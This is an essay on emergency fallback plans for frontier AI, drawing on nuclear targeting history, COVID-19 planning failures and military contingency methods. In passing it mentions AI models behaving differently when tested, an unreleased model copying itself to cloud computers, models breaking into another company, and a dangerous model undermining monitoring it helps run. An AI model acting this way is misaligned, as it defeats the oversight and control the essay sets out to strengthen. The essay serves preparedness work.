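# Lessons from defense contingency planning and pandemic playbooks for AI fallback plans

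## What a fallback plan is and where it can fail

A fallback plan is one that an organization prepares in advance in case its main course of action fails or becomes too dangerous. Governments have kept such plans for decades to prepare for nuclear war, the loss of their leaders, and pandemics. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, now need similar plans because they may learn only during training or after release that a model can do more harm than anyone expected. The government plans have a mixed record. Officials ignored some of them, some did not fit the event that occurred, and some required actions that nobody could take.

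A fallback plan specifies what particular people should do when a developer's main strategy stops working. The main strategy is what the developer means to do if things go tolerably well: train a model, test it, and release it with safeguards. A risk assessment describes what could go wrong and how badly, and a general safety policy sets rules for ordinary work. An organization can have all three in good order and still have no fallback plan.

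In *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, published in Georgetown Security Studies Review, AI policy researcher Akash Wasil pointed to this gap in the executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked. The order told the Departments of Commerce and Energy to develop tests for dangerous capabilities, but it didn't say what the government should do once a test found one. If a test showed that a new system could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, officials would have to improvise a response in a hurry. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) at the research organization RAND found a similar gap in the AI industry's published safety frameworks in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside anyone's control and that control is hard or impossible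 to regain. They found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should set off an emergency response.

### Three bodies of experience

Nuclear planners had to settle in advance who could give which orders if there were only minutes to decide and the president might already be dead. They developed plans for continuity of government, which are arrangements to keep lawful leadership and essential functions working after an attack or disaster. Nobody has tried the core of these plans in a nuclear war, so the evidence about them comes from alerts, exercises and smaller emergencies.

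Military staffs that plan ordinary operations get more practice, because many of their plans are used against an opponent. They distinguish branches from sequels. A branch is an option within a plan for changing course if circumstances change during the current operation. A sequel is a plan for the next operation, which depends on whether the current one ends in success, failure or stalemate.

Pandemic preparedness has had the most recent full-scale test, COVID-19. US officials had written a playbook in 2016, and Congress has since created an Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in the Executive Office of the President. The office runs drills, clarifies which agency is responsible for what, and advises the President directly. Wasil would like to see all three functions copied for AI.

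### The kinds of AI fallback

Pausing training is the mildest measure in one respect, because the developer stops changing the model but existing copies keep working. OpenAI paused training more than once in 2026. Restricting access limits who may use a model, for instance to a few vetted organizations instead of the public. A developer can also cut off a model's use of tools or the network. The model can still produce text, but it can no longer run code, browse the internet or send messages, which removes most of its ways of acting on the world. Shutting a system down stops every copy the developer runs, along with whatever customers have built on it.

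The fifth kind, a government emergency order, can require any of the other four. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) uses the term "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure for halting AI development on demand. The paper was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier AI. It distinguishes the switch from the halt itself, and a government could want the switch without having decided whether to halt.

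The United States has already issued one such order, without much of that infrastructure. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models: Fable 5, which was public, and Mythos 5, which a small number of partners used without the same safeguards. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 came back nineteen days after the order. Japan Today's *U.S. order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism* described an outright government ban on a domestic company's advanced model as unprecedented. The case also shows how one kind of fallback can turn into another, since an order to restrict access led to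 a shutdown.

More such powers may follow. A bipartisan bill in Congress would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it judges capable of "catastrophic harm". Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reported on the bill after OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. A November 2026 blog post, Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, counted three pending proposals for such emergency powers from California and Congress.

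An imaginary frontier AI developer has a fallback plan that is so far only one sentence long: "If our strongest model becomes too dangerous to run as usual, we suspend its training, testing and tool use." The plan includes testing because a model being tested often takes actions, sometimes with tools and on deliberately dangerous tasks. It leaves open what happens to customers who only exchange text with the model. It also doesn't specify what observation would start the suspension, who would order it or how to end it.

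### Six conditions

For a plan like this to help, six things must all hold.

1. **The plan fits the event.** Suspending a model does nothing about a copy that a thief already has. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, work through a scenario in which a foreign state steals a model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model what it is. They conclude that the government would have few options afterwards and should put most of its effort into prevention.
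2. **Someone notices the trigger.** A trigger is an observation or finding, stated in advance, that obliges someone to decide whether to start the plan, or that starts it automatically. Noticing may be hard: Somani and colleagues warn that models may behave differently in tests than in use.
3. **Someone with authority decides.** In the loss-of-control scenario that Wasil and colleagues describe, the company's safety team sees the danger and asks for a slowdown. The leadership refuses, for fear that a less careful competitor will get there first.
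4. **The capability exists.** Capability here means the people, equipment, legal powers and access needed to carry out the action. Anthropic's missing nationality check was a gap of this kind.
5. **People know their part.** For the first 48 hours of a loss-of-control emergency, Wasil and colleagues want the federal government to halt development of the system, secure its weights and bring together AI and national security experts. Each of those is a job for somebody, who had better not be hearing of it for the first time.
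6. **Someone can end the measures.** The stand-down is the decision, and its conditions, to end emergency measures and return to normal operation. Without one, leaders may hesitate to start a suspension at all, or drop it at the first commercial pressure.

The conditions multiply. Write C1 to C6 for the six, and read P(C2 | C1) as the probability that the second holds given that the first does. Then:

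P(plan helps) = P(C1) × P(C2 | C1) × P(C3 | C1, C2) × … × P(C6 | C1 to C5)

If each of the six conditions has an 80% chance of being met, the plan's chance of working is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26%. The 80% is illustrative, since nobody has measured these numbers for any AI plan. But a plan with no single glaring weakness can still fail about three times out of four. Making one condition certain and leaving the rest at 80% raises the chance of success only to 33%. For an even chance, all six would need to be at about 89%.

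It is important that each figure is conditional on the earlier ones. People tend to ask six separate questions (how likely is it that we notice? how likely is it that someone decides?) and multiply the answers. That is right only if the conditions fail independently, and often they don't. An organization that never gave its plan an owner or a budget will probably have a badly chosen trigger, an untested control and staff who have never seen the document, all for the same reason.

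To see how much this can change the result, suppose that 80% of plans are real and meet each condition 95% of the time, while the other 20% exist only on paper and meet each condition 20% of the time. Across all plans, each condition still holds 80% of the time, as before. But the chance that all six hold is now about 59%, more than double the earlier figure, because most failures occur in the same 20% of plans. A plan that meets the first condition is probably real, so its chance of meeting the second rises to 91%.

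That improves the average chance, but anyone whose plan exists only on paper has a chance of under one in ten thousand. The emergency itself can also cause several parts of a plan to fail together. If the model that has become dangerous also runs part of the company's monitoring, the company may not see the event that should trigger the plan. Similarly, a second way of cutting off a model's tools adds little protection if both ways depend on the same administrator's account.

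### Plans written to reassure

Paper plans are common enough that researchers have studied them. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke uses the term "fantasy documents" for plans that organizations use to convince audiences that dangerous systems are safe and that experts are in charge. Such a plan can serve its writers' purpose even if it fails most of the six conditions.

Clarke told the story of the phrase during the BP oil spill of 2010, in the University of Chicago Press' *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, he went to Valdez, the Alaskan port where the trans-Alaska pipeline ends, and found in the public library that the town had a plan for nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. The oil industry did have spill plans, and claimed it could respond successfully to a spill of 8.4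 million gallons. Clarke also gives a breakdown for 4,000 barrels (168,000 gallons), a fiftieth of that amount. Weathering and evaporation would take 400 barrels, skimmers would collect 1,000, and another 1,000 would disperse. Of the 1,600 that reached the shore, crews would recover 1,500. Together, the skimmers and shore crews would recover 62.5% of the oil. Clarke would call a response successful at 20%, and he says no response on open water had ever recovered that much.

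The planners based their numbers on assumptions from small spills in fairly sheltered water, where a cleanup can work, and applied them with little change to a huge spill. Mauro Guillén (2001), who reviewed the book for *Administrative Science Quarterly*, considers this kind of borrowing central to Clarke's argument. Electric utilities knew a lot about storms but very little about reactor accidents, so they adapted their storm plans to reactor accidents, which made deep uncertainty look like an acceptable risk. Guillén's favorite example is the US Postal Service's plan for nuclear war, which set out the lines of command, who would replace anyone killed, and what transport was available. In the early 1980s, members of Congress asked who would be left to write letters or pay bills. Judged by the six conditions, the plan did fairly well on authority but very badly on fitting the event.

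Guillén reads Clarke as tracing fantasy documents to conflicts among companies, regulators, courts, local governments and protest groups, not to a few cynical managers. An AI developer is in a similar position when governments, customers and critics all want to see an emergency plan. It has strong reasons to produce one, whether or not it can carry it out.

Guillén complains that Clarke's book is inconsistent about whether fantasy documents do harm. In some places Clarke seems to think that organizations file the plan and carry on as before. Towards the end he suggests that they become less vigilant, learn less and may neglect prevention, because people believe a remedy is ready. Guillén suspects that the second view is correct, though he wanted better support for it, and if he is right, a fantasy document is worse than no plan.

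An old reply to all this is that the value lies in the planning and the document hardly matters. In November 1957 President Eisenhower told a conference of the National Defense Executive Reserve, civilians who would join the government in an emergency, that "plans are worthless, but planning is everything". He had heard this long before in the Army, according to the Eisenhower Library's quotation collection. An emergency is by definition unexpected, so it will not go as planned, but people who have worked through the problem will be better prepared for what does happen.

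*Twenty Criteria for Evaluating Disaster Planning and Managing* (Quarantelli, 1994), which draws on some four decades of disaster studies, treats the written plan as only one part of planning, along with meetings, drills, mutual aid agreements, the positioning of supplies and informal links between groups. The links matter because disasters bring together organizations that have never worked with each other. Researchers counted 346 organizations at a massive fire near Nanticoke, Canada, in 1990. Even if a plan had gotten the order of events wrong, drawing it up could still have taught some of those people whom to call.

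This answers less of Clarke's argument than it first appears to. Quarantelli also warns that communities sometimes think they are prepared merely because they have a written plan, and Clarke reviews several disasters in which realistic planning reduced the harm. Both object to treating a disaster as a large accident. Planning gives people knowledge and contacts, which help them notice a problem, decide what to do and know their part. These help much less with capability. If oil skimmers don't work on the open sea, crews who know each other well still can't use them there. Planning also leaves few useful contacts if one policy officer wrote the plan alone, or if everyone who took part has since left.

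The invented developer's staff would learn a lot from spending a few afternoons discussing what "too dangerous" means in their one-sentence plan and who would have to take part in the decision. But before the company promises that it can suspend the model within an hour, somebody should test that in a timed drill.

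## Choosing which emergencies to plan for

When COVID-19 arrived in early 2020, the United Kingdom's only strategy for a disease on that scale was for influenza. The Department of Health had published it in November 2011, after a review of the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Officials expected it to work for other respiratory diseases too ("ready for flu, ready for anything"). Nobody updated it in the following eight years, so it included no lessons from later rehearsals such as Exercise Cygnus in 2016. Ministers virtually abandoned it once the coronavirus struck. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the official UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

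The mistake began in the national risk assessment. For each kind of risk, officials wrote a single "reasonable worst case scenario", a version of the event that they considered challenging but plausible. They wrote two for infectious disease. In the 2019 edition, one was an influenza pandemic that would make half the population ill and kill 820,000 people. The other covered any new disease except influenza, and officials put it at 2,000 casualties and 200 deaths. They had no scenario for a new virus that was not influenza but spread as widely. COVID-19 was caused by such a virus, and it killed over 200,000 people in the UK, according to the UK Government's *Introduction and principles (UK wide)* (2026).

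The figure of 200 deaths came from the outbreak of SARS, another coronavirus, in 2002 and 2003. The department's expert committee had advised that an outbreak like SARS was likely, but that nobody could yet estimate the likelihood or impact of a larger one. The department used SARS as its only model anyway. In effect, it treated the lack of an estimate as a reason not to plan for a larger outbreak.

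This left a gap in planning for contact tracing in large outbreaks. The health service had a program for rare, dangerous diseases that routinely tested, traced and isolated contacts, but only in small outbreaks. Large outbreaks came under the influenza strategy, which made no provision for mass contact tracing. The risk assessments also claimed repeatedly between 2008 and 2019 that the department had a national contingency plan for SARS, which sounds a lot like one of Clarke's fantasy documents. Hallett asked for the plan but never received it, and she is not satisfied that it ever existed.

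### Planning to cope instead of planning to prevent

The 2011 planners assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5% of those would die. For the 67 million people in the UK in 2020, that gives:

67,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.025 = 837,500 deaths

This figure is unmitigated, meaning it leaves out anything the government might do to slow the disease. The 2019 risk assessment reasonably left out countermeasures because their effect depends on the virus and is therefore hard to predict. But the strategy treated the deaths as more or less inevitable. Its stated aim was to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 additional deaths in as little as 15 weeks, perhaps half of them within three weeks. People who said the UK was well prepared meant that it should be able to manage deaths on this scale.

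Matt Hancock, the health secretary at the time, told the Inquiry that this was a much bigger error than planning for influenza instead of a coronavirus. He had an obvious interest in blaming the strategy, which he had been responsible for since July 2018, but he is probably right. An influenza plan with large-scale testing and contact tracing would have been useful against COVID-19, while a coronavirus plan for managing the dead would not have saved many people. Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, only "half" agreed. He thought officials had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic, but that it was still sensible to have a practical plan for when everything else fails.

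Some of this criticism may be hindsight. Experts across the Western world did rank influenza as the greatest pandemic threat, and Hallett accepts that it still is. Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat responsible for the risk assessment, said that it didn't realistically have the capacity to develop many pandemic scenarios. Some departments called COVID-19 a "black swan", an event that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Hallett rejects this, because SARS and the related disease MERS had recently shown what coronaviruses could do. It would have been enough to ask what would happen if a disease like SARS spread as easily as influenza, without predicting COVID-19 in particular.

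Hallett recommended that risk assessments cover prevention and a range of scenarios for each kind of emergency. In its response, the UK Government (2025) agreed that planning should not rest on one scenario and said departments must now develop several. But it kept the reasonable worst case as the benchmark for building general response capabilities, and declined to write the single UK-wide emergency strategy she wanted, which it considered unwieldy. It also promised to try, by 2026, a method that assesses risks by how prepared the country is instead of how likely the event is.

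In March 2026 the government finally replaced the influenza strategy. The new one covers five routes of transmission: respiratory, oral, blood or sexual contact, touch, and carriers such as mosquitoes. It makes containing the first cases an explicit stage and calls for flexible capabilities that can grow quickly. The headline worst case has barely changed, at 840,000 deaths in an unmitigated respiratory pandemic. That number is a reasonable measure of what prevention is worth, but the UK Government (2026) states that the strategy is not a plan for responding to a pandemic. Health officials have a respiratory response plan, which they tested in draft. They are due to adapt it to the other four routes but have not yet done so.

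### Two methods from defense planning

Military planners have long had a similar problem, since they can't be sure whom they will fight or where. James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. Planners using this method start with an existing plan and identify what would have to be true for it to work.

Suppose a government intends to stop a dangerous AI model by ordering cloud companies to cut off the computers it runs on. Officials first list the assumptions that would force a major change of plan if they turned out to be false. One is that every copy of the model runs on computers within the country. They then mark the assumptions that a plausible event could break, and this one is clearly vulnerable, because a thief could take a copy abroad. For each vulnerable assumption they add three things:

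- A **signpost** is a warning that the assumption is weakening, such as a failed attempt to move the model's weights out of the developer's network.
- A **shaping action** helps to keep the assumption true. The developer could limit how much data can leave the servers that hold the weights.
- A **hedging action** prepares for the assumption to fail. The government could agree with its allies in advance on how they would cut off a copy in their own data centers.

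A signpost indicates that the plan itself may need to change, unlike a trigger, which starts the plan.

The method would have suited the UK strategy well. The strategy rested on the premise that it would almost certainly be impossible to contain a new virus, either in its country of origin or on arrival in the UK. But countries had contained SARS in 2003, so the premise was vulnerable from the start, and building some capacity for mass contact tracing would have been a natural hedge. The method's weak point is the list of assumptions. People rarely write down an assumption that nobody around them doubts, so it helps to include an outsider.

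Capability-based planning starts with the abilities needed rather than with a plan. Paul Davis, also at RAND, described it in a 2002 report as a way to find capabilities that would be useful in a wide range of circumstances, and to choose among them within a budget. Without a budget, planners could list every useful capability and never have to choose.

An AI developer might consider three emergencies: a thief copies the model, the model attacks outside computers through its tools, or the model gives a user written instructions for building a weapon. A government contact who answers at night and good records of who used the model and what it did would help in all three. Cutting off the model's tools helps only in the second, but it might stop an attack that is already under way, which the other two measures do not do. A company that can prepare only two of these measures would leave out the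 tool cutoff if it chose by counting the emergencies in which each one helps.

### A trial on AI emergencies

Capability-based planning still depends on which scenarios planners choose. The US Department of Homeland Security derived its list of target capabilities from 15 national planning scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), this skewed the list towards terrorism, and the scenarios kept shaping it long after the threats had changed.

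Their remedy is to sample scenarios systematically. They take four classes of AI emergency: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. For each class, they choose three axes with two values each and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. For loss of control, the axes are whether access to the AI capability is concentrated or diffuse, whether the harm is tangible or intangible, and whether AI systems have begun to improve themselves recursively. If several scenarios fit a combination, they include the more severe ones. The full grid would have 32 scenarios, but the paper gives the size of the library as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

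The paper defines a capability as a function applied to a target, such as containing a model's deployment, and lists 65 of them. For each pairing of a capability with a scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions, which the paper calls gates: whether the scenario creates a need for the capability, whether a competent government could put it in place in time without specific preparation, and whether it is necessary, meaning that nothing could realistically replace it. The rater then scores the capability's effectiveness and its side effects, each from one to three.

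A government can then apply whichever decision rule matches its priorities. A capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it passes the rule.

| Decision rule | A capability passes in a scenario if |
|---|---|
| No-regret | the scenario calls for it, it helps at least partly, and its side effects are not severe |
| Decisive-only | it changes the course of the crisis, and its side effects are not severe |
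| Do-no-harm | it helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | it helps at least partly and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | it passes the load-bearing rule in a scenario that threatens human existence |

Mengesha and colleagues have so far rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and they did the rating themselves. Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if this holds up, a government could start building these capabilities before it has agreed on how much risk it accepts. However, all five rules require a capability to help at least partly, so some agreement between them is expected. Coordination is useful almost everywhere, but it seldom ends a crisis by itself. Under the decisive-only rule, mobilizing institutions passed in just 4% of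 scenarios, while containing deployment came first with 32%.

The raters judged that some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. If that is right, a government with most of the capabilities might still fail. Even if each of the 12 had a 95% chance of working, and they failed independently, the chance that all of them would work is only about 54%. The raters also judged that governments could improvise only one of the 13.

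The count of 12 necessary capabilities is tentative. A capability counts as necessary if other measures depend on it and the response would fail without those measures, so capabilities early in the chain of dependencies tend to qualify. The true number could also be higher, because nobody has rated the remaining 52 capabilities. Mengesha and colleagues call their results illustrative and say they don't hold them strongly. They admit that a rating is an informed guess where no state has acted before, and that another team would have drawn up different scenarios. The method also doesn't determine when to act or assess what a particular government can already do. For now, the pilot shows that a small team can carry out the procedure, and it offers a hypothesis about loss of control that experts should test.

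### How much detail to plan in

After COVID-19, several British officials turned against detailed plans. Christopher Wormald, the top civil servant at the health department, told the Inquiry that "we were overreliant on plans, period", and that his department now thought more about flexible capabilities. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, said that nobody can keep a specific response ready for everything that might happen. This is also a good argument when planning for AI emergencies, because a new model may be able to do things that nobody considered when writing the plan.

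But general capabilities leave a lot undecided. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased model that copies itself to rented cloud computers. A specific case like this lets officials ask questions that a general goal such as "improve coordination" doesn't raise, including who would detect the copying, which agency would be in charge, and what legal power would make the cloud company act. An earlier paper, *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026), proposed a registry in which developers, cloud companies and government agencies would all file their responses to the same scenarios. Each would state what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. A reviewer could then discover that two organizations were each waiting for the other, and the organizations could settle the matter before an emergency.

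A general sense of the danger is also a poor substitute for working through a specific case. Chorev and Predd (2025) point out in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that American leaders could foresee many of the trends behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. But they mostly hadn't planned for the hardest forms those trends might take, and had to rework their strategies in a rush.

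The British experience is weaker evidence against detailed planning than Wormald's remark suggests. The 2011 strategy was narrow about the disease but vague about the response. Hallett complains that it described what to expect instead of what to do and who should do it. It might have done better with more scenarios and more detail in each. A sensible approach for AI is to work through several very different emergencies in detail, treating each as a test of the plan rather than a forecast. Planners should first build the capabilities that most of these emergencies need, then add the few that could decide the outcome of the worst ones.

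The invented developer starts with its one-sentence plan to suspend the model's training, testing and tool use. After an afternoon with the three emergencies above, the staff add a second line:

"We assume that every copy of the model runs on computers we control, that the danger comes from the model's actions rather than what it writes to users, and that our monitoring does not depend on the model."

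The middle assumption is the most vulnerable. Suspending tools would not stop a user from getting written instructions for a weapon, so the staff record that emergency as one this plan does not cover. Their signpost is a test result showing that the model's written answers give real help with such a weapon. As a hedge, the company prepares to allow only vetted customers text access. The staff also find that the last assumption is already false, because the model sorts the company's security alerts. They ask the engineers to set up a separate system for sorting the alerts.

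## Writing options instead of a single script

Once planners have chosen their emergencies, they have to write down what people should do in each, and what to do instead if the first course of action stops making sense. US military staffs learn a standard method for this from Joint Publication 5-0, the manual for planning operations that involve more than one service. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Planning Series* calls it the keystone document for joint planning. The manual is official guidance, but a commander's own judgment comes first. The 2017 revision, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Planning*, added a requirement for the major commands to offer their superiors several feasible options. It also treats contingency plans as branches and sequels of the campaign plans that direct daily operations.

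A staff starts with a base plan and plays it through on paper. One group describes the first move, another describes how the opponent would react, and the first group responds. Wherever the base plan stops being the best choice, the staff notes a possible branch. It also lists the ways the operation could end, since each ending may need a sequel. A decision point is the moment when the commander must choose between two courses.

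Decision points often come earlier than people expect. Suppose reserve troops need three days to reach a river crossing, and the enemy could get there in five. The commander has to decide by the end of the second day, so a report that arrives on the fourth day is too late. For each decision point, the staff therefore write down what the commander must know by then and who will find it out. This includes information about the opponent, such as whether the enemy is heading for the crossing, and about the commander's own side, such as whether the reserve can still move.

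Five decision points with two answers each give 32 possible paths, and each path needs its own people, supplies and legal checks. Most staffs can fully develop only a few, so it makes sense to choose the likely paths and those that would take longer to prepare than the warning time allows. The rest can have a paragraph each.

### A pandemic plan with exits

US Northern Command is the headquarters responsible for military operations in and around North America. Its draft pandemic plan, *USNORTHCOM Branch Plan 3560* (2017), is a branch of a larger plan for helping civilian authorities, so the planners could leave many general matters, such as the area of operations, to that larger plan. The draft replaced a 2009 plan that covered only pandemic influenza. The planners still considered a new respiratory disease, particularly influenza, the most likely threat, but they also asked their staff to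 think through a local outbreak of MERS and a regional outbreak of plague.

They divided the response into six phases:

| Phase | Starts when | Can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Prepare | It is always under way | Phase 1 |
| 1. Protect | Health or intelligence analysts judge a disease to be a high risk and the Secretary of Defense approves, or an order arrives to carry out the plan | Phase 2, or Phase 5 if the outbreak declines |
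| 2. Mitigate | The disease starts to impair the command's essential work | Phase 3, or Phase 5 if the outbreak declines |
| 3. Respond | Superiors approve a request for help or decide to deploy forces | Phase 4 |
| 4. Stabilize | Military and civilian authorities agree that support can shrink | Phase 5 |
| 5. Transition and recovery | Forces start going home | Phase 0, with a warning not to return too early |

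The exits to Phase 5 let the command skip steps in a mild outbreak, so the plan is more than a script. Some decision points also lead to other plans. For instance, if analysts can trace the disease to someone who released it, the commander must decide whether to start a plan for countering weapons of mass destruction.

Timing can also be hard at another decision point, in Phase 2, when the commander decides whether to ask for reservists. They normally need 30 days' notice for a mobilization of more than 30 days. The planners assume that an outbreak lasts 6 to 12 weeks in one place. To have reservists on hand for the second half of a six-week outbreak, the commander would have to ask for them nine days before it began. In a twelve-week outbreak, the deadline would be day 12. But the planners also assume that it may take months to learn how deadly a new disease is, so the commander has to base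 the decision on information available sooner, such as how many staff are already off sick.

The planners foresaw worldwide competition for ventilators, face masks and gloves. They assumed that hospitals would be overwhelmed at the peak, stockpiles would be insufficient at first, and a vaccine would take at least six to nine months after scientists identified the disease. Three years later, COVID-19 caused severe shortages of these supplies.

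However, the forecast led to few real options. One decision point in Phase 1 is whether to request more medical supplies, if any are available, which is a weak option when the planners expected supplies to be scarce everywhere. They did tell the logistics staff to track stocks and reduce any shortfalls, but US Northern Command's first priority was to keep its own forces working, and the Department of Health and Human Services led the national response. A branch for scarce masks would have needed someone with the power to buy or make them, and the command had to leave most of that work to others.

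Phases can also mislead senior leaders. An NDU Press article (2017) on the revised planning manual explained that strategic plans would no longer use phases, although operational and tactical plans still would. Presidents and defense secretaries need to be able to escalate or de-escalate, but a fixed sequence encourages everyone to expect the next phase. The most serious case of this problem occurred more than fifty years before the article.

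### One plan for nuclear war

In the late 1950s, several US commands had nuclear weapons and their own plans for using them, so they often aimed at the same targets. In August 1959 General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, proposed a single plan. He wanted nuclear attacks "pre-planned for automatic execution to the maximum extent possible", with little need for communication once a war had begun. This was reasonable, since a Soviet attack might destroy the headquarters that would have to send new orders. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, objected that a single plan would lose the flexibility of letting several commanders carry out their own strikes. President Eisenhower backed the single plan in August 1960 and insisted that the first strike be simultaneous.

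The result was SIOP-62, the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962, which took effect on April 1, 1961. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004) reconstructs the plan from declassified documents. If the United States had enough warning to strike first with all its committed forces, it would send over 3,200 nuclear weapons to 1,060 targets in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries. If it had to retaliate with only the forces on high alert, it would send 1,706 weapons to 725 targets.

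These two options differed mainly in how many forces were ready, not in what the president was trying to achieve. Army officers complained that the weapons would hit the same targets whether the United States struck first or second. In a retaliatory strike, some weapons would land on bomber bases after the bombers had left.

The journalist Fred Kaplan, who saw Navy files on the plan, gives 175 million expected deaths for the alert forces and 285 million for the full force. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) reports other estimates, including 104 million Chinese and 2.3 million Polish deaths. The targeting staff based their calculations on blast and mostly ignored fire, so their figures were probably too low.

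General David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, noticed the Chinese deaths on a briefing chart and, in Kaplan's account, asked whether the United States could leave China out if China wasn't fighting. General Thomas Power, who directed the targeting staff, said he hoped nobody would think of it, "because it would really screw up the plan". Shoup put his objection in writing in February 1961. Eisenhower had approved a policy in 1959 that allowed attacks on China "as necessary", but the targeting staff had put every communist country on a single list. Shoup admitted that the procedures had some language on withholding strikes, but he didn't think it would work in practice. The targeting staff defended the plan as "designed for execution as a whole" and argued that leaving out any category of target would make the attack less effective.

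General Lyman Lemnitzer, Twining's successor, briefed President Kennedy on the plan on September 13, 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. The briefing text, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), describes the plan's purpose as the "optimum employment" of US nuclear forces in the initial attack. Lemnitzer was largely right to argue that the plan was well coordinated and met its objectives, but an attack on targets across Europe and Asia was a poor response to a dispute over access to one city.

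Kennedy's staff were already looking for a smaller plan. *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), a summary written for Kennedy's military adviser Maxwell Taylor, describes an alternative by the White House aide Carl Kaysen. He proposed using a small force for a surprise attack on the Soviet weapons that could reach the United States. Part of his reasoning, according to documents released by the National Security Archive, was that 26 of the essential targets were staging bases that US forces didn't need to hit in the first wave. This was still an alarming plan for starting a nuclear war, but Kaysen had started with an objective and asked which targets it required. General George Decker, the Army chief of staff, had objected that SIOP-62 was instead based on what the available forces could strike.

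### The long search for smaller options

The next plan, SIOP-63, allowed presidents to withhold some attacks and to strike only military targets. It came into force in August 1962, according to the page that reproduces Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964), so it was in use during the Cuban missile crisis that October. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that a Joint Staff team briefed Kennedy on it on September 14. The options were still huge, and one insider later described them as "five choices for massive retaliation".

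Richard Nixon returned to the problem in 1970, when he asked publicly whether a president should have no choice after a nuclear attack except to order the mass destruction of enemy civilians. After several years of study, he signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242 on January 17, 1974. It directed the military to prepare limited nuclear options, so that a president could use a small part of the force and then try to end the war at the lowest feasible level of conflict. The military also had to keep forces in reserve, so that the enemy would still have something to lose and therefore a reason to stop.

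Burr finds that the overall structure of the attack options didn't change fundamentally until the late 1970s, after pressure from the Nixon and Carter administrations. Getting a substantially different set of choices therefore took more than fifteen years from Shoup's question, even though several presidents and defense secretaries wanted one.

Even then, civilian officials knew little about how the planners had turned their instructions into targets. In 1989 Franklin Miller, a civilian Pentagon official, began a review with the support of Defense Secretary Dick Cheney. His team compared the presidential guidance with the target plans, which earlier civilian officials had rarely been able to examine. Participants say they found far more weapons assigned to targets than the guidance seemed to require. General Lee Butler, who took over Strategic Air Command in January 1991, has said he went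 through some 12,500 targets one by one. The review led to deep cuts in the target list. Much of the record is still secret, so this history depends heavily on people who were proud of what they had done. Still, comparing the plans with the guidance was an obvious check, and nobody had done it properly for decades.

### Why the single script lasted

Part of the reason was technical. The targeting staff timed the weapons so that the first ones would destroy air defenses and open corridors for the bombers that followed. If a president removed China or Poland at the last moment, bombers might have to fly past defenses that nobody had attacked. Power's answer to Shoup was callous, but it probably described a real difficulty. To remove a target safely, planners have to work out before the crisis what else depends on it.

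The planners also controlled details that decided how large the attack would be. An early draft of the national targeting policy asked for a 90% chance of severe damage to each Soviet nuclear target. If each weapon has a chance p of destroying a target, and the weapons succeed or fail independently, then the number needed for a required chance P is:

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p)

Cutting P from 90% to 70% reduces n by almost half, and raising it to 99% doubles n, whatever the value of p. In February 1961, Herbert York, the Pentagon's director of research, likewise told Defense Secretary Robert McNamara that a 70% requirement would halve the forces needed and a 99% requirement would double them. This percentage had a larger effect on the size of the war than many of the choices presidents were offered, though few presidents would think of it as a major decision.

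Outsiders also had trouble challenging the planners' expertise. Strategic Air Command, which controlled most of the bombers and missiles, had argued that it should run the planning because it had powerful computers. A Navy investigation in October 1960 found that the command used computers for less than 5% of the targeting work. By then Power was already director, and the Joint Chiefs had only a few weeks in November and December to review the finished plan.

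Secrecy made this harder to correct. The planners created a special category of classified information for SIOP-62. George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, got access because he carried a letter from the president giving him about as much authority as the defense secretary. He reported that the damage requirements could be producing "overkill". Eisenhower said the numbers frightened the devil out of him, but he had only weeks left in office and the plan went ahead. Burr thinks it possible that no civilian official has ever seen the complete plan. Kennedy's naval aide wrote in August 1962 that the president's emergency briefcase lacked some information about the plan, because Lemnitzer had said the president couldn't start it without consulting the Defense Department anyway.

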